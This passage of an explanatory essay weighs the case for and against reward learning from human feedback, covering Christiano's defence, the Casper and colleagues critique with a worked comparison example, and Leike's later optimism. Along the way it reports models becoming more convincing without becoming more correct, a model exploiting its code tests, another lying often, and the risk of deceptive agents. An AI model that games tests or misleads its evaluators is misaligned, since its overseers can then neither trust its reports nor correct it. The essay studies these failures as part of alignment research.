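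If Amodei is right, the research sped up AI more than one would conclude from comparing ChatGPT with an imitation-trained chatbot. Christiano said in 2023 that the argument for harm was stronger for safety-minded researchers' help in training language models than for reward learning. On Amodei's account, the two are hard to separate, because reward learning was a reason for training the language models.

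However, it explains only why his group wanted larger models. In another conversation, he agreed with a colleague that they had also scaled up models to forecast progress, so that others would take them and their safety concerns seriously. Other people at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had their own reasons to build bigger systems. Amodei was also speaking as the head of a company that sells large models, and that company benefits if people believe the effort to build them began as safety research.

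### Does reward learning hide problems?

Critics also worry that reward learning gives developers a false sense of security. It trains a model to stop doing things that look bad, so the failures that remain are the ones that look fine. A company might fix the obvious problems, see good behavior, and lose interest in anything deeper.

Christiano thought obvious problems would not necessarily lead companies to look for a better solution. Companies that could not use reward learning would find cruder ways to remove the symptoms. He added that researchers can still train models without reward learning, or have a weak overseer train a model and a stronger overseer check the results. Reward learning makes it easier to create realistic examples of a system misleading its overseer, which researchers can then study.

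The 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues support both sides. They used the design Christiano had in mind. Checking the models' output against known answers showed that the models had mainly become more convincing, but a developer without those answers would have seen only that approval was rising.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote the most thorough published critique, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It lists 23 problems, 13 that better methods could address and 10 that it calls fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take something other than reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult tasks well and the ability of systems to mislead people.

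One of their examples shows how comparisons can train a reward model to prefer the worse action even when evaluators are careful. Suppose action A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise scores it 0. B's average score is 4, yet A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer A. If an assistant helped the evaluator recognize B's value 60 percent of the time, B would win most comparisons and the reward model would learn to prefer B.

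The example shows why the 2018 plan called for a better-informed judge. Much of the critique is compatible with that plan, since Christiano and Leike also thought that unaided human judgment would fail on hard tasks. Casper and colleagues quote Christiano's description of reward learning as a basic solution that helps researchers get to harder problems. They worry mainly that its success will lead developers to rely on it too heavily, when people will struggle to notice many of its failures.

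Casper and colleagues doubt that AI assistance can provide a complete solution, because developers who use one AI system to give feedback on another must first make sure that the system giving feedback is aligned. For this reason, recursive reward modeling starts with an assistant that people can evaluate without AI help, but nobody has shown that the process stays reliable over many rounds. They recommend combining several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

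### Could the whole approach be wrong?

One objection is that training on human evaluations cannot produce safe advanced AI, even with assistance. Christiano conceded that this objection would be very powerful if true. Reward learning would then not have been a first step toward safe advanced AI, and most of the benefits he claimed for it would not exist. Working on it would also have hidden the approach's failure from other researchers.

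He did not think critics had shown this. Almost all of their arguments apply to systems beyond human level, and he thought it was unclear how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether training would produce deceptive systems if developers took simple countermeasures. In his view, the existing arguments could make deception plausible but could not justify being 90 percent confident in it rather than 50 percent. He also thought researchers might still fundamentally improve the method. His defense of the first step therefore depends on predictions about systems that did not exist in 2023.

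Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, has since become more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been unsure whether language models would stay aligned as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, since this training might produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people. Some early results worried him: Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited the test cases meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Exploiting tests is the kind of reward gaming that learned rewards were supposed to reduce, and it can return whenever developers go back to rewards computed by a program.

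traeai's *Jan Leike on X*, an automated summary of one of his posts, reports that he credits reward learning with making alignment practical for large language models. He has also been careful about how far his optimism extends. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his warning that people still have to do the work of solving a solvable problem. In a passage from the January 2026 post that appears in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, he wrote that researchers were still doing alignment on "easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman yet. The good results he describes therefore come mostly from systems whose work people could still judge, and those are the systems for which reward learning needed no amplification.
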